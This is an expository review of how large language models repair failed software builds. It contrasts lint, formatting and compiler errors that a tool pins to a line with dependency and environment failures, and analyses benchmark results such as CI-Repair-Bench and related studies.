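# Large language models and software repair: errors in a line of code versus dependency and environment failures

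## What breaks in a software build, and how a repair is attempted

Automated program repair uses software to find and correct faults in other software. Most current systems rely on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code that can generate both. Such a system takes a failing project and returns a patch, a set of edits to the project's files.

The central claim about these systems is that they repair a fault far more often when a checking tool locates it in the code than when it comes from outside packages, configuration or the machine. Muna, Rafi and Chen (2026) tested this in *CI-Repair-Bench* on 567 failures from public Python projects. GPT-5-mini, the best of their four models, repaired 35.5 percent of formatting failures and none of the 48 package-installation failures. That gap could come from the failures themselves, the software around the model or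 the way researchers score a repair, so the claim needs checking against other evidence.

### One change, from upload to test result

A programmer uploads a code change, called a commit, to the server where the team keeps the project. On many projects, the upload starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically runs installation, building, style checks and tests. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, calls the whole run a workflow. A workflow consists of jobs, and each job consists of steps that run in order on one machine. GitHub starts each run on a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps nothing from the previous run.

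Each run therefore has to recreate the project's environment. The environment is everything outside the project's own code that the code needs to run: the operating system, system libraries, language version, packages, services and settings.

GitHub's example workflows for Python first copy the project's code onto the machine, then install a version of Python. Next, Python's package installer, pip, installs the packages listed in `requirements.txt`. This file is a manifest, which declares the packages a project needs. Outside packages that a project needs are called dependencies, and the packages that those dependencies need are transitive dependencies. pip's resolver looks for a set of versions that satisfies every declared constraint. Some projects also keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions chosen so that the next run installs the same ones.

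Without exact versions, a run can change even when nobody has changed the code. GitHub's examples often specify Python `3.x`, which means the newest release of Python 3 on the day of the run. A workflow that specifies no version uses whichever version is installed on the machine, and GitHub warns that this differs between its machines.

Projects in compiled languages then go through a build, in which a compiler translates the source code into something the machine can execute. Many Python projects skip this step. Next, other tools check the code without running it. A formatter checks layout, such as spacing and the order of import lines. A linter looks for forbidden or suspicious patterns, and a type checker looks for mismatched types, such as text where a function expects a number. A tool that finds a fault prints a diagnostic, a message that usually gives a file, a line and a rule or error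 code. The tests run last. They are small programs that call the project's code and compare the result with the expected one.

Any of these stages can fail, and the log (the text that all the commands print) differs depending on which one did. Muna and colleagues use such differences to sort CI failures into 12 types. A formatter prints "would reformat", and a linter prints a rule code such as E501. Syntax errors and crashes leave a traceback, the list of function calls in progress when the program stopped. A package problem may appear as a version conflict from the resolver, an error while pip builds a package, or a later error when the program starts and Python cannot find a module. Environment failures include missing system libraries, unsupported language versions and outside services that don't respond.

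Most of the argument about language models depends on a coarser division of failures into three kinds. A localized tool-enforced failure is one that a tool reports at a given place in the code and that an edit at or near that place can remove. A dependency failure comes from missing, conflicting or changed packages. An environment failure comes from the environment rather than from the project's own code.

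### How one fault hides another

By default, a step in GitHub Actions runs only if every earlier step in its job has succeeded. If the packages won't install, the linter and the tests never start, so the log doesn't show the faults they would have found.

Sousa and Correia (2026), in *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows*, recommend stopping a workflow when a step fails. Steps that depend on the failed one may use invalid inputs and produce misleading results, and they tie up machines that the rest of the team is waiting for. The drawback Sousa and Correia list is that other defects can stay undetected until a later run.

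How much a failure hides depends on how the project has divided its workflow. Separate jobs run in parallel unless one is set to depend on another, so a failed style check in one job need not block the tests in another. A project can also set a run to continue after a failure. GitHub's own example uses the `continue-on-error` setting to do this for the formatting check until the team has cleaned up its old code.

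A build log may describe only part of what a repair system has to fix. The 567 failures that Muna and colleagues collected have 893 type labels, about 1.6 each, and their logs usually show only the first failing step. A model that corrects the one visible fault can still end up with a failed run. Earlier faults can hide more, since a package that will not install can conceal both a linting fault and a broken test later in the same job. Dependency failures may therefore be hard to repair partly because they occur early in the build and hide other faults.

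Some pipelines save their progress when they stop. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) describes one that delivers SAP HANA, a commercial database. When a step fails, the pipeline aborts and keeps a recovery file, and a restart skips every step that succeeded and repeats the one that failed. This works well if the cause lies in the failed step, or in a remote service that was briefly down. If an earlier step finished without an error but produced a wrong result, the restart skips that step and the mistake remains.

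### The four steps of a repair

To repair a failed run, a person or program has to read the failure output, find the cause, change something, and run the check again. The system that Muna and colleagues built for their experiments does each step in a fairly typical way.

The first step is to read the CI log, which can be too long for a model to take in at once, so the system cuts it into segments. If there are too many, it keeps the most recent ones, and earlier ones only if they contain an explicit sign of failure, such as an error message. The model reads these segments in turn and summarizes what failed and which files the log mentions, under instructions not to speculate beyond the log.

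To find the cause, the system starts from the files changed in the failing commit and in earlier commits, back to the last successful run where possible. The model discards files with no clear link to the failure and marks suspicious line ranges in the rest.

If the build fails because the code breaks a rule of a formatter or linter that the project already uses, the model writes the commands to install and run that tool, and the tool makes the edit. Otherwise, the model rewrites the marked lines and changes as little else as possible.

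The system then applies the patch and reruns the project's workflow. The oracle is the check that decides whether a repair counts as successful. Here, it requires every job in the workflow to pass. Many other studies accept a repair once a chosen set of tests passes. That standard is easier for a patch with untidy formatting to meet, but harder to interpret.

This system goes through the four steps once and submits one patch. An agent is a language model that runs commands and reads the results in a loop, so it can repeat the steps many times. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and sets its limits. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved by a single attempt, and any@3 is the share solved by at least one of three. The same system scores at least as high on any@3 as on pass@1, so the two figures are not directly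 comparable.

### An unused import

Ruff, a Python linter, has a rule (F401) against importing a module, such as the standard module `os`, and never using it. A test case in Ruff's source code shows the diagnostic for a three-line file that breaks this rule. The diagnostic includes the line number, the rule code, the underlined name, the message "`os` imported but unused", and a suggestion to remove the import. In ordinary use, it also includes the file name.

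This kind of fault needs almost no diagnosis because the error appears on the line that causes it. The repair deletes one line, and rerunning the linter immediately confirms the fix. In some cases, Ruff can make the edit itself, without a language model.

The message does not show whether the import was intentional. Astral's documentation page for the rule, *unused-import (F401)*, mentions code that imports a module only to check whether it is available, and code that imports a name to pass it on to other parts of a program. For both, it recommends an edit other than deletion. A comment in Ruff's code also warns that deleting imports can break public interfaces when the file defines what a package offers its users. A careless deletion would clear the linter error but could still cause a failure that appears only in tests or in use.

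### A wrong version of Node

DataHub is an open-source catalogue of an organisation's data. It combines services in Java, tools in Python and a web frontend that needs Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) followed an agent as it tried to set up the project. The agent's seventh command successfully installed Node 17, and commands 11 and 12 installed the frontend's packages. At command 14 the agent checked whether the frontend worked, and the check failed.

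The failure involves three pieces of software that the DataHub team did not write. The frontend uses webpack, which packs many JavaScript files into a few. Webpack computes a hash of its material, a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes, and older versions do this with the MD4 algorithm. Node gets its hashing from OpenSSL, a cryptography library. Node 17 switched to OpenSSL 3.0, and Griggs warned in the release announcement, *Node v17.0.0 (Current)*, that the new library was stricter about which algorithms it allows.

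OpenSSL 3 moved the MD4 hashing algorithm to a separate module for retired algorithms, described in OpenSSL's manual page *OSSL PROVIDER legacy*. Node 17 doesn't load this module by default. Li and colleagues write that OpenSSL 3 removes the old hashing, but MD4 is still available. The OpenJS Foundation's *Node.js 17 is here* includes a one-line command that creates an MD4 hash in Node 17 once the user adds the flag `--openssl-legacy-provider`.

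Users in webpack's *nodejs 17* issue thread posted the usual error text for this fault, a numeric code followed by "digital envelope routines::unsupported". A reader can gather that some cryptographic operation isn't available. The traceback in the Kwant project's report, *Nodejs 17 breaks webpack 5*, also shows that the failing call was creating a hash, but the lines it lists come from Node and a third-party package, not the project's own code. Neither the error text nor those lines mention MD4 or a version of Node that would work, and neither points back to an installation seven commands earlier, which had reported success.

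Li and colleagues trace this kind of problem to the weak signal from an install step. A package manager can report that a package was installed correctly, but it cannot confirm that the version suits the project or is compatible with packages installed before or after it. Only building and running the whole project can confirm this, and that happens at or near the end.

Several changes would get the frontend running. In the webpack thread, some people go back to Node 16, some upgrade webpack to a release with a fix, and some add the flag, which Griggs calls a temporary workaround. One contributor preferred the older Node because the flag might bring back insecure cryptography. Another option is to set a different hash method in webpack's configuration, but this did not help the Kwant project, because one of its dependencies loads files through a package that uses MD4 regardless. Each remedy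 changes a different place (the setup commands, the manifest and lockfile, a settings file, an environment variable), and the error message does not indicate any of them.

Undoing the last command doesn't help either. The wrong Node and the packages installed under it would still be there, which is why the system Li and colleagues propose returns to a state saved before Node was installed. An agent also couldn't always look up the right version. An older DataHub developer guide lists Java, Python and Docker as requirements but gives no Node version. The guide now points to a project file that specifies Node 22. Node 22 also comes with OpenSSL 3, so presumably the frontend's tools have changed since, and "use an older Node" would be the wrong lesson.

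A repair system like the one described above would have trouble here from the start. In a long log, its filter could drop the output of command 7, because a successful installation prints no error. Its search through recently changed files would find nothing if no commit had caused the failure. But this error is well known, and a model trained on the webpack thread could go straight from the error text to the Node version without any other evidence from the log. It would not have that help with a similar but rarer mismatch.

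### Why SWE-bench leaves such failures out

The best-known benchmark for repair by language models is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks built from problem reports in real projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and writes a patch, which is checked by running the project's tests. The tests run in a container, a packaged file system in which somebody has already installed the right language version and every dependency. Muna and colleagues point out that the evaluation therefore excludes failures in installation and package resolution, as well as those caused by changed tools. Fixing the environment is sensible because a failed test can then be attributed to the patch rather than to a change in a package.

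Preparing those containers has become a research problem of its own. One baseline in *EnvPilot* (2026), a study of agents that set up environments, is a separate module from SWE-bench-Live, a later member of the same family. The module is used only to choose a base system, install the dependencies and check that the tests run. Another baseline is SWE-agent, which was designed for SWE-bench, so the researchers had to adapt it from repairing code to installing software.

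SWE-bench also leaves out most of the easy errors in this comparison. It judges patches by running tests, so a patch that breaks a formatting or linting rule can still pass. It measures whether a model can fix faults in the code's behavior when the environment already works, a task that falls between the two examples above. A high score is poor evidence about whether a model could have got DataHub's frontend to start.

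## Repair rates by type of failure on 567 real build failures

Unlike SWE-bench, CI-Repair-Bench, which Muna and colleagues released in April 2026, includes failures like the unused import and the wrong version of Node. It scores both kinds in the same way, so it tests fairly directly whether language models repair one kind more often than the other. The researchers report a large gap between formatting errors and package failures. Their explanation of the gap is less certain, because they also treated the two kinds differently when they chose cases and built the repair system.

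### Choosing the cases

Muna and colleagues began in early 2025 with public Python projects that had at least 1,000 stars and forks (bookmarks and copies by other GitHub users) and some activity in the previous 90 days. GitHub deletes logs after 90 days by default, so inactive projects would have had none to collect. In each project's history, the team looked for a failed run and the next successful run of the same workflow on the same branch (line of development).

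The changes between those two runs contain the developers' repair, usually mixed with unrelated work. To isolate it, the team picked out the changes related to the failure, applied them to the failing commit in stages and reran the workflow. They kept the smallest set that made the workflow pass as the reference patch. This patch shows which files needed to change, but a model's patch doesn't have to resemble it.

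The team also simplified the workflows. Many projects run the same job on several operating systems and Python versions, and the team removed most of these repeated runs, along with steps that publish releases. They kept the installation, build, style-check and test steps unchanged. They dropped cases where the developers' own fix gave a different result under the simplified workflow.

That left 567 failures from 103 projects. (Muna and colleagues give 105 on the dataset's download page.) The project agno has 84 failures and axolotl has 51, together almost a quarter of the benchmark, and the six largest projects make up 44 percent. One project with an unusually strict linter or a fragile test suite can therefore shift the repair rate for a type of failure.

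### One patch per failure

The repair system is the one described earlier, which reads the log, searches recently changed files for the fault and submits one patch. The system gives the model each file's recent changes and a description of the failed jobs, and the model classifies the file as suspicious or not.

The prompt for this step requires strong evidence and instructs the model not to "infer indirect relevance". Only the files that pass this test are then searched for faulty lines.

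This procedure suits formatting failures well. The log includes the file's name, and the file is probably in the latest commit because someone has just edited it. The project's formatter then fixes the formatting.

A build may instead fail because a package's maintainers published a release that breaks the installation. The package's name may appear in the log, but no recent commit caused the failure. Unless someone has edited the manifest since the last successful run, it isn't among the suspected files, so the system can't find the line that needs changing.

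The system submits only one patch, so the model can't use the rerun's result to correct a wrong guess or fix a second fault that the first had hidden.

### Overall results

GPT-5-mini repaired 18.9 percent of the failures, DeepSeek-Coder 15.9 percent, DeepSeek-Chat 13.2 percent and GPT-4o-mini 7.9 percent. These Pass@1 scores correspond to about 107, 90, 75 and 45 repaired runs out of 567. A case counted as unrepaired if the system produced no patch that would apply. GPT-5-mini produced a usable patch in 455 cases, and about three-quarters of those patches failed the rerun.

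The models differed much less at finding the fault than at repairing it. Muna and colleagues measured how often the file a model ranked as most suspicious was one that the reference patch changes. The rate was 45.3 percent for GPT-5-mini, 42.5 percent for both DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-4o-mini, and 41.6 percent for DeepSeek-Chat. GPT-4o-mini picked a correct file as often as DeepSeek-Coder but repaired half as many failures.

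The team concludes that finding the right file is necessary but not sufficient for a repair. That seems right, though their measure is lenient because it counts one correct file as a success even when the repair needs several. Even by this measure, GPT-5-mini often goes wrong early. In about 41 percent of cases, the reference patch changes none of the first five files the model suspected.

In a second experiment, the team replaced the model's step-by-step reading of the log with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. Every model got worse:

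| Model | Model reads the log in steps | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 15.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 13.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9% | 1.9% |

With GPT-5-mini, keyword search cut the cost of the whole benchmark from $295 to $62, or from $2.76 to about $1.03 per successful repair. However, the keyword version called the model to analyze logs only 408 times for 567 failures, so at least 159 failures apparently got no written analysis. Some of the drop in repairs may come from those cases rather than from worse summaries.

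### Results by type

The next table gives the number of repairs for each type of failure when the model reads the log in steps. The percentages are for GPT-5-mini.

| Type of failure | Labels | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 43 (35.5%) | 33 | 25 | 17 |
| Linting | 208 | 37 (17.8%) | 36 | 29 | 17 |
| Test failure | 115 | 15 (13.0%) | 11 | 12 | 4 |
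| Runtime error | 85 | 9 (10.6%) | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Syntax error | 68 | 7 (10.3%) | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Assertion error | 28 | 2 (7.1%) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dependency | 148 | 10 (6.8%) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Package installation | 48 | 0 (0%) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Configuration | 34 | 1 (2.9%) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | 32 | 1 (3.1%) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Documentation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Type checking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
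| All | 893 | 126 | 117 | 93 | 57 |

In this scheme, "dependency" covers version conflicts and missing modules, and "package installation" covers errors that occur while pip installs a package the resolver has already chosen.

Formatting and linting failures together have 329 labels, of which GPT-4o-mini repaired 34 (10 percent) and GPT-5-mini repaired 80 (24 percent). Dependency, package installation, configuration and environment failures together have 262 labels, of which GPT-4o-mini repaired 9 (3.4 percent) and GPT-5-mini repaired 12 (4.6 percent).

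Muna and colleagues take this as evidence that success depends on "signal locality, not model strength". A signal is local when the error message identifies both the broken rule and where the code breaks it. A version conflict error doesn't show which constraint to relax, and a missing package error doesn't show which file to change. In their view, stronger models improve on failures that models could already partly handle, but not on the rest.

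### Labels are not failures

All of these figures count labels, and one failed run can have several. A run with a formatting fault and a broken test adds one to the total for each type. It counts as repaired only if the whole workflow passes, so if a model fixes the formatting but not the test, the run counts as unrepaired for both types.

Some runs have more than one failure label, which affects the repair rates a good deal. GPT-5-mini's 107 repaired runs have 126 labels, so at least 88 of them have only one. The repaired runs average 1.2 labels each, compared with about 1.7 for the runs it failed to repair. A type of failure that usually occurs alongside others will have a low repair rate even if it is easy to fix. Rates for single-label runs would separate a type's own difficulty from the effect of other faults, but the team reports only the combined rates.

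The labels are uncertain too. On the download page, Muna and colleagues show a sample case from the project cloud-init, with a log from a job that runs mypy, a type checker. The case is labeled "Syntax Error" and "Code Linting". Another sample, from the project MindsDB, failed in a job that installs packages and then checks the project's list of requirements. The fix shortened one Python file by a line, and the label is "Code Linting". Someone judging by the job rather than the fix might have called it a dependency failure.

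The team has since relabeled the benchmark. *RETRACE* (Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 565 cases and 1,907 labels, or 3.4 per case. Type-checking labels rose from 2 to 243 and configuration labels from 34 to 172, while syntax error labels fell from 68 to 14 and environment error labels from 32 to 12.

Only 92 cases in the new version have a single type of failure, while at least 241 must have had one under the old labels. The new count covers the whole repair, from the failing version to the developers' fixed version, so it probably includes faults that did not appear in the first log.

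If the new labels are more accurate, the denominators in the April table are wrong, and it's hard to tell whether each rate would rise or fall. There would also be far fewer runs that a single formatting command could fully repair.

### Does the location of the error decide the outcome?

GPT-5-mini repaired 43 of 121 formatting failures and 0 of 48 package installation failures, a difference too large to be chance. The 95 percent interval, roughly the range of true repair rates compatible with a result, is about 28 to 44 percent for formatting and 0 to about 7 percent for package installation.

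The rates for the smaller types are much less precise. DeepSeek-Chat repaired 3 of 32 environment errors (9.4 percent), with an interval from about 3 to 24 percent. That range includes GPT-5-mini's rate for linting. The 9.4 percent rate also contradicts the team's summary, which puts dependency, configuration and environment failures "below 9%" for every model and both ways of reading logs. All these intervals assume that the cases are independent, but many come from the same few projects, so the real uncertainty is larger.

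Locality also doesn't predict very well how the failure types rank by repair rate. A syntax error comes with a file and a line number, yet GPT-5-mini repaired syntax errors slightly less often than test failures. DeepSeek-Chat did as well on runtime errors (12 of 85) as on linting (29 of 208), and GPT-4o-mini did better on syntax errors (7 of 68) than on linting (17 of 208). Formatting stays ahead of the other large types for all four models but linting doesn't, although Muna and colleagues describe three stable tiers with both at the top for every model.

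Formatting failures have a higher repair rate than linting failures, and there is a simpler explanation for this. Both kinds of message give a location, but a formatter can rewrite any file it flags, while many linting rules have no automatic fix. Since the system runs the project's own tools where it can, the formatting rate partly measures how often a model can choose and run the right command. Models also repair single linter warnings far more often when nothing else in the build has to pass.

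GPT-5-mini repaired more than twice as many runs as GPT-4o-mini with the same prompts and surrounding software, so the model matters. The numbers are too small to show whether a stronger model helps with the hard types. Formatting and linting repairs rose by a factor of 2.4, while repairs of the four hard types rose by a factor of 1.3. If the labels were independent, the 95 percent interval for the second factor would run from about 0.6 to 3.2, so the hard types could have improved at the same rate as formatting. Even a 2.4-fold increase from GPT-4o-mini's 9 repairs would cover only about 8 percent of the 262 labels.

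Across all four models, replacing keyword search with step-by-step log reading raised the number of formatting and linting repairs from 142 to 237, and the number of repairs for the four hard types from 10 to 40. The increase was proportionally larger for the hard types, although from a very low base. This also doesn't fit well with the idea that they are stuck.

### How the design affects dependency and environment failures

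Searching recently changed files works badly when no commit caused the failure, as with the overnight release. The instruction not to infer indirect relevance makes this worse, because the link between a manifest and a crash elsewhere in the program is nearly always indirect.

The benchmark accepts only patches to existing files, so a model can't add a missing lockfile or a new settings file. These are common fixes for dependency and configuration failures, but few formatting repairs need a new file.

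Allowing only one attempt also limits repair more for failures that hide later ones, such as installation errors, because the run may still fail after a correct first patch. Muna and colleagues write that single-pass repair can't reliably provide the reasoning these failures need, and they call for iterative validation. Their experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap would remain with iteration.

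The benchmark includes a pair of commits only if the developers changed at least one Python file between them. This rule excludes the simplest dependency repair, in which someone pins a package to an older version in `requirements.txt` and changes nothing else. It also excludes repairs made only in the workflow file, such as choosing a different version of Python. The rule may therefore make the benchmark's dependency failures harder than usual.

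The team also removed workflows that need passwords or other secrets, special machines or outside services, and cases whose results shifted because package versions changed. These are some of the worst environment failures, so the environment category is probably easier than it is in practice. At least three of the ten sample cases start a service called `pypi_wayback` before the job. PyPI is the public index that pip downloads from, so the name suggests an archived copy of the index, which would keep package versions fixed.

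I can't tell from the published figures which of these effects is larger.

### The age of the models, and later runs

None of the four models was recent as of December 2026. They include a July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini and an August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini, both small, cheap models.

The two DeepSeek columns may not represent different models. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the company merged its chat and coding models in September 2024 and let users reach the merged model under either name. It upgraded `deepseek-chat` to a new version that December, and the log has no later entry for `deepseek-coder`. If both names still led to the same model when the team ran its tests, the difference between 90 and 75 repairs is random variation between runs. GPT-5-mini's lead of 17 repairs over DeepSeek-Coder would then mean little, though its lead of 62 over GPT-4o-mini would still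 be far too large to dismiss. This is hard to check because DeepSeek scheduled the name `deepseek-chat` for retirement in July 2026.

The *RETRACE* experiments, published in October 2026, test newer models on the relabeled benchmark and still require the whole workflow to pass. Muna and colleagues ran the models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that can run commands and check its own edits. They set aside 157 of the earliest repairs as a record of past experience and tested on the other 408 cases. Without that record, the agent's Pass@1 was 19.6 percent with MiniMax-M2.5 (February 2026) and 23.3 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026). These are small gains over the 18.9 percent in the first experiment, which used a slightly different set of cases.

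Examples from past repairs helped more. *RETRACE* identifies which change in a past repair fixed which problem, and gives the agent the examples that resemble the current failure. It also warns the agent about problems that have recurred in the same project's workflow, even if the current log doesn't show them. This raised Pass@1 to 31.9 percent and 32.8 percent. A simpler method that supplied ready-made repair plans from the same history did slightly worse than using no history.

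The warnings about recurring problems suggest that hidden faults are part of the difficulty, although the team didn't test them separately. The agent still never sees a full rerun of the workflow before it submits, and its instructions forbid it to edit workflow files, where the fix for some environment failures belongs. Muna and colleagues don't report repair rates by failure type, so these runs can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

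### Other tests of build repair

An earlier benchmark, *Long Code Arena* (2024), includes a task on repairing failed CI runs, with 77 cases by Muna and colleagues' count. It also uploads each patch to GitHub and reruns the workflow. It is not an independent check, because its dataset, *lca ci builds repair*, contains the first case in CI-Repair-Bench, a failing commit from the Diffusers project.

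*CI-Bench* draws 100 failures from BugSwarm, an older collection of reproducible build failures, and reruns each one in its original environment. It tests three repair systems built around a language model, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The best success rates were 36 percent for SWE-agent, 32 percent for Agentless and 13 percent for AutoCodeRover. CI-Repair-Bench uses different cases and checks, so comparing their overall success rates doesn't show which benchmark is easier.

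Two other studies hold the model fixed and change the software around it, which is another way to test the remark about model strength. In *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 128 broken builds from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for security faults by feeding programs generated inputs. Of these, 112 are compilation or dependency failures.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Agentless repaired 10 builds. The team's own system, FuzzMedic, repaired 62 with the same model. It works for up to eight rounds and can return to an earlier saved state when an edit makes things worse. Changing the model inside FuzzMedic made little difference, as GPT-5.5 Instant repaired 58 builds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 64.

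On 64 of the cases, FuzzMedic repaired 35, while a bare agent with the same model and the same number of rounds repaired 4, so retrying alone does not explain the result. FuzzMedic's success also did not depend on finding the commit that caused the failure, which it did in 39 percent of the builds it repaired and in 42 percent of the failed attempts that reached the repair stage. Zhao and colleagues chose the system's limits on the same 128 cases they tested it on, so the figure of 62 is probably a little high.

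*Automating Android Build Repair* (Son, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with different sets of tools on 184 broken Android builds. A version that could only propose edits repaired 19.4 percent of the dependency failures at the first attempt. An agent with a general command line repaired 40.9 percent. A third version had no command line but had three special tools for running the build, running any command of the Gradle build system, and switching the Java version. It repaired 77.8 percent.

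The percentages in that category fit a group of 66 cases, but its reported count is 43, so Son and colleagues may have swapped two columns. The other column shows a similar rise, from 30.2 to 84.1 percent. A more serious problem is that many failures in the category are closer to a mismatch between code and package versions than to a package that won't install. The researchers created these failures by taking a working commit and restoring older build files, and they traced 28 of the 43 to errors that the compiler reports in the source code.

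## Errors that a tool pins to a line of code

On CI-Repair-Bench, where every job in the workflow has to pass, GPT-5-mini repaired 35.5 percent of formatting failures and 17.8 percent of linting failures. Researchers who give a model one diagnostic at a time report much higher rates, often above 80 percent, even with small or old models. Having the location seems to help. But the usual check on such a repair is to run the tool again, and some edits pass without removing the fault.

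### From diagnostic to edit

*LLM-Based Repair of C++ Implicit Data Loss Compiler Warnings* (You, Choi and Hong, 2026) gives reasons why compiler warnings are easier to repair than bugs that appear only at runtime. The compiler reports the exact location, and its message describes the problem and often suggests the kind of fix needed. The fix tends to be small and close to the reported line, and recompiling immediately shows whether the warning is gone. Most of this also applies to linters and type checkers.

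*BitsAI-Fix* (Li, Long et al., 2025) describes a repair loop at ByteDance. A linter checks a change awaiting review and reports the file, line and rule for each error. A parser extracts the function containing that line, along with the definitions of whatever the function refers to directly. The model receives this code with the linter's message and writes a patch that gives the exact text of the lines to replace and the new lines. Line numbers would be less reliable because they shift when someone edits the file. The system applies the patch and reruns the linter. If the error remains, the model tries again, up to three times by default. The developer then accepts, changes or rejects the result.

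When a tool pins an error to a line of code, it almost eliminates two of the four steps of a repair, reading the failure output and finding the cause. A linter usually runs in seconds, so a wrong guess wastes little time.

### Repairs that need no model

Some errors have only one correct fix, and the tool that finds the error can compute it. The usual examples are code formatting and the order of import lines, where a language model only has to run the right command.

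Few rules about the content of code work like this. SonarQube, a widely used code analyzer, applies 479 rules to Java by default. Sorald, which uses no language model, has hand-written fixes for 30 of them. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) tested Sorald on 1,000 SonarQube warnings from 106 Java projects. Sorald had fixes for the rules behind only 62 of the warnings. It produced an edit for 55 of these, and 43 of the edits removed the warning without causing new ones or breaking the build or the tests.

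Sorald takes only about half a minute per warning, but it applies the same edit whether or not the warning is right. Six of the 62 warnings were false alarms, and following the rule in those cases would have broken the code.

### Lint errors and code-quality warnings

Li and colleagues at ByteDance tested models on 2,271 lint errors in Go, the company's main programming language. A patch counted as correct if the code compiled and the linter no longer reported the original error. DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) fixed 73.2 percent, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fixed 53.8 percent. Training the Qwen model on this task with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, raised its score to 84.7 percent. After the system had been retrained for several weeks, senior engineers judged 84.8 percent of its fixes in real use to be correct.

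Models also tend to make too many edits. In 12 percent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 made more separate edits than there were errors. The trained model did so in 1.7 percent of cases after the team added a small reward penalty for each extra edit.

CodeCureAgent, Joos and colleagues' system, has more freedom than ByteDance's. It can search the whole project, read the documentation for a rule and edit several files. It runs on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. One part decides whether a warning is genuine, and a second then edits the code or, for a false alarm, adds a comment that makes SonarQube ignore the line.

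Every edit has to pass three checks:

1. The project must build.
2. SonarQube must no longer report the warning and must not report any new ones. An edit can move the lines below it, so the system first matches the old line numbers to the new ones.
3. The project's tests must pass.

When a check fails, the error output goes back to the agent, which has up to 40 cycles to produce an acceptable edit. In OpenTripPlanner, a journey-planning program, SonarQube had flagged code that unpacks archive files without limiting their size, so a small malicious archive could expand until it filled the machine. The agent's first edits had syntax errors, which the build exposed. The next version built, but it repeated a piece of text often enough to cause a new warning. After the agent fixed that, two tests failed because its new limit on compression was too strict, and the agent raised the limit.

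Joos and colleagues call an edit that passes all three checks plausible. CodeCureAgent produced plausible edits for 968 of the 1,000 warnings (96.8 percent), and each warning took about four minutes and three cents on average. Two earlier systems, CORE and iSMELL, reached 67.6 and 62.8 percent with the same model. Neither builds the project or runs its tests before submitting an edit, and neither can change more than one file, so the software around the model again makes a large difference.

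The team also switched the checks off in stages. With no checks, 751 of the edits would have passed the build, SonarQube and the tests. Using the build check alone raised this to 861, adding SonarQube raised it to 961, and adding the tests raised it to 968. The tests made little difference, either because the edits rarely broke anything or because the tests seldom ran the edited lines.

One of the researchers then checked 291 cases by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the set. The agent had handled 251 of them (86.3 percent) correctly, with 170 correct repairs and 81 false alarms that it rightly suppressed. Rare rules count as much as common ones in this sample, so the rate for a typical warning could be higher or lower.

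### Compiler errors

In *Auto-repair without test cases*, Fu, Eldh and colleagues (2025) studied compiler errors in a large industrial embedded product (software built into a device). They sampled about 1,000 errors from more than 40,000 that the product's CI system had recorded in its C and C++ code over a year. The code was confidential, so they used four open models small enough to run inside the company, each with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested each patch on a copy of the CI system to avoid disturbing the developers' builds.

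The best model, CodeLlama, produced a passing build for 19 percent of the errors when the prompt contained the whole source file. It reached 49 percent when the prompt contained the error log, a few lines of code around the error and an example of how a person fixed the same type of error. With up to three attempts it reached 63 percent, and a fourth and fifth attempt did not raise the rate further. About 64 percent of the successful repairs took less than eight minutes.

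The study counted a patch as successful if the build passed, so the team asked two experienced developers to judge 100 of the passing patches. On average, they found that 17 matched the historical fix or what they would have written themselves, another 66 were plausible, and 17 were implausible. That makes 83 percent of the sampled passing patches reasonable. If the sample is typical, roughly 52 percent of all the errors received a reasonable fix.

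Fu and colleagues use "dependency-related" mostly for faults such as a wrong include line, which a small edit to one source file can remove, rather than for packages that won't install. Most of the fixes span one to four lines. *PhantomRun* (2026) reports a similar finding for open-source embedded projects, where most fixes are two lines or fewer.

Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) measured how much compiler feedback alone helps in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*. They gave 699 C programming tasks to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model first wrote every program once, without help. In the second condition, the model received its own code and any errors from the gcc compiler, for up to five rounds.

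With access to a compiler, every model produced more programs that compiled, with gains of 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. The share that compiled rose from 92.0 to 99.9 percent for Llama 3.3, the largest model, and from 18.0 to 97.4 percent for Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, which was higher than any model achieved without a compiler. Nearly all of the gain came within three rounds.

Feedback reduced some types of error more than others. On the tasks where it helped most, undefined references (calls to a function that the compiler's tools cannot find) fell by 87 percent and syntax errors by 75 percent, but answers in the wrong programming language fell by only 44 percent. Kjellberg and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly an error message points to a fix. For example, a C compiler given a Python program produces a string of errors, none of which indicates that the program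 is in Python.

Two-thirds of the undefined references came from a missing `main`, the function where a C program starts. This error has no line in the source file because the function isn't there. The models still fixed most of these errors, so a message that implies one obvious fix may matter more than one that gives a location.

Programs that compile don't necessarily work. Kjellberg and colleagues checked the programs for three of the tasks by hand, 48 in each condition. With compiler feedback, the number of failed programs fell from 26 to 14, but the number of fully correct ones rose only from 12 to 16, and the rest worked in part.

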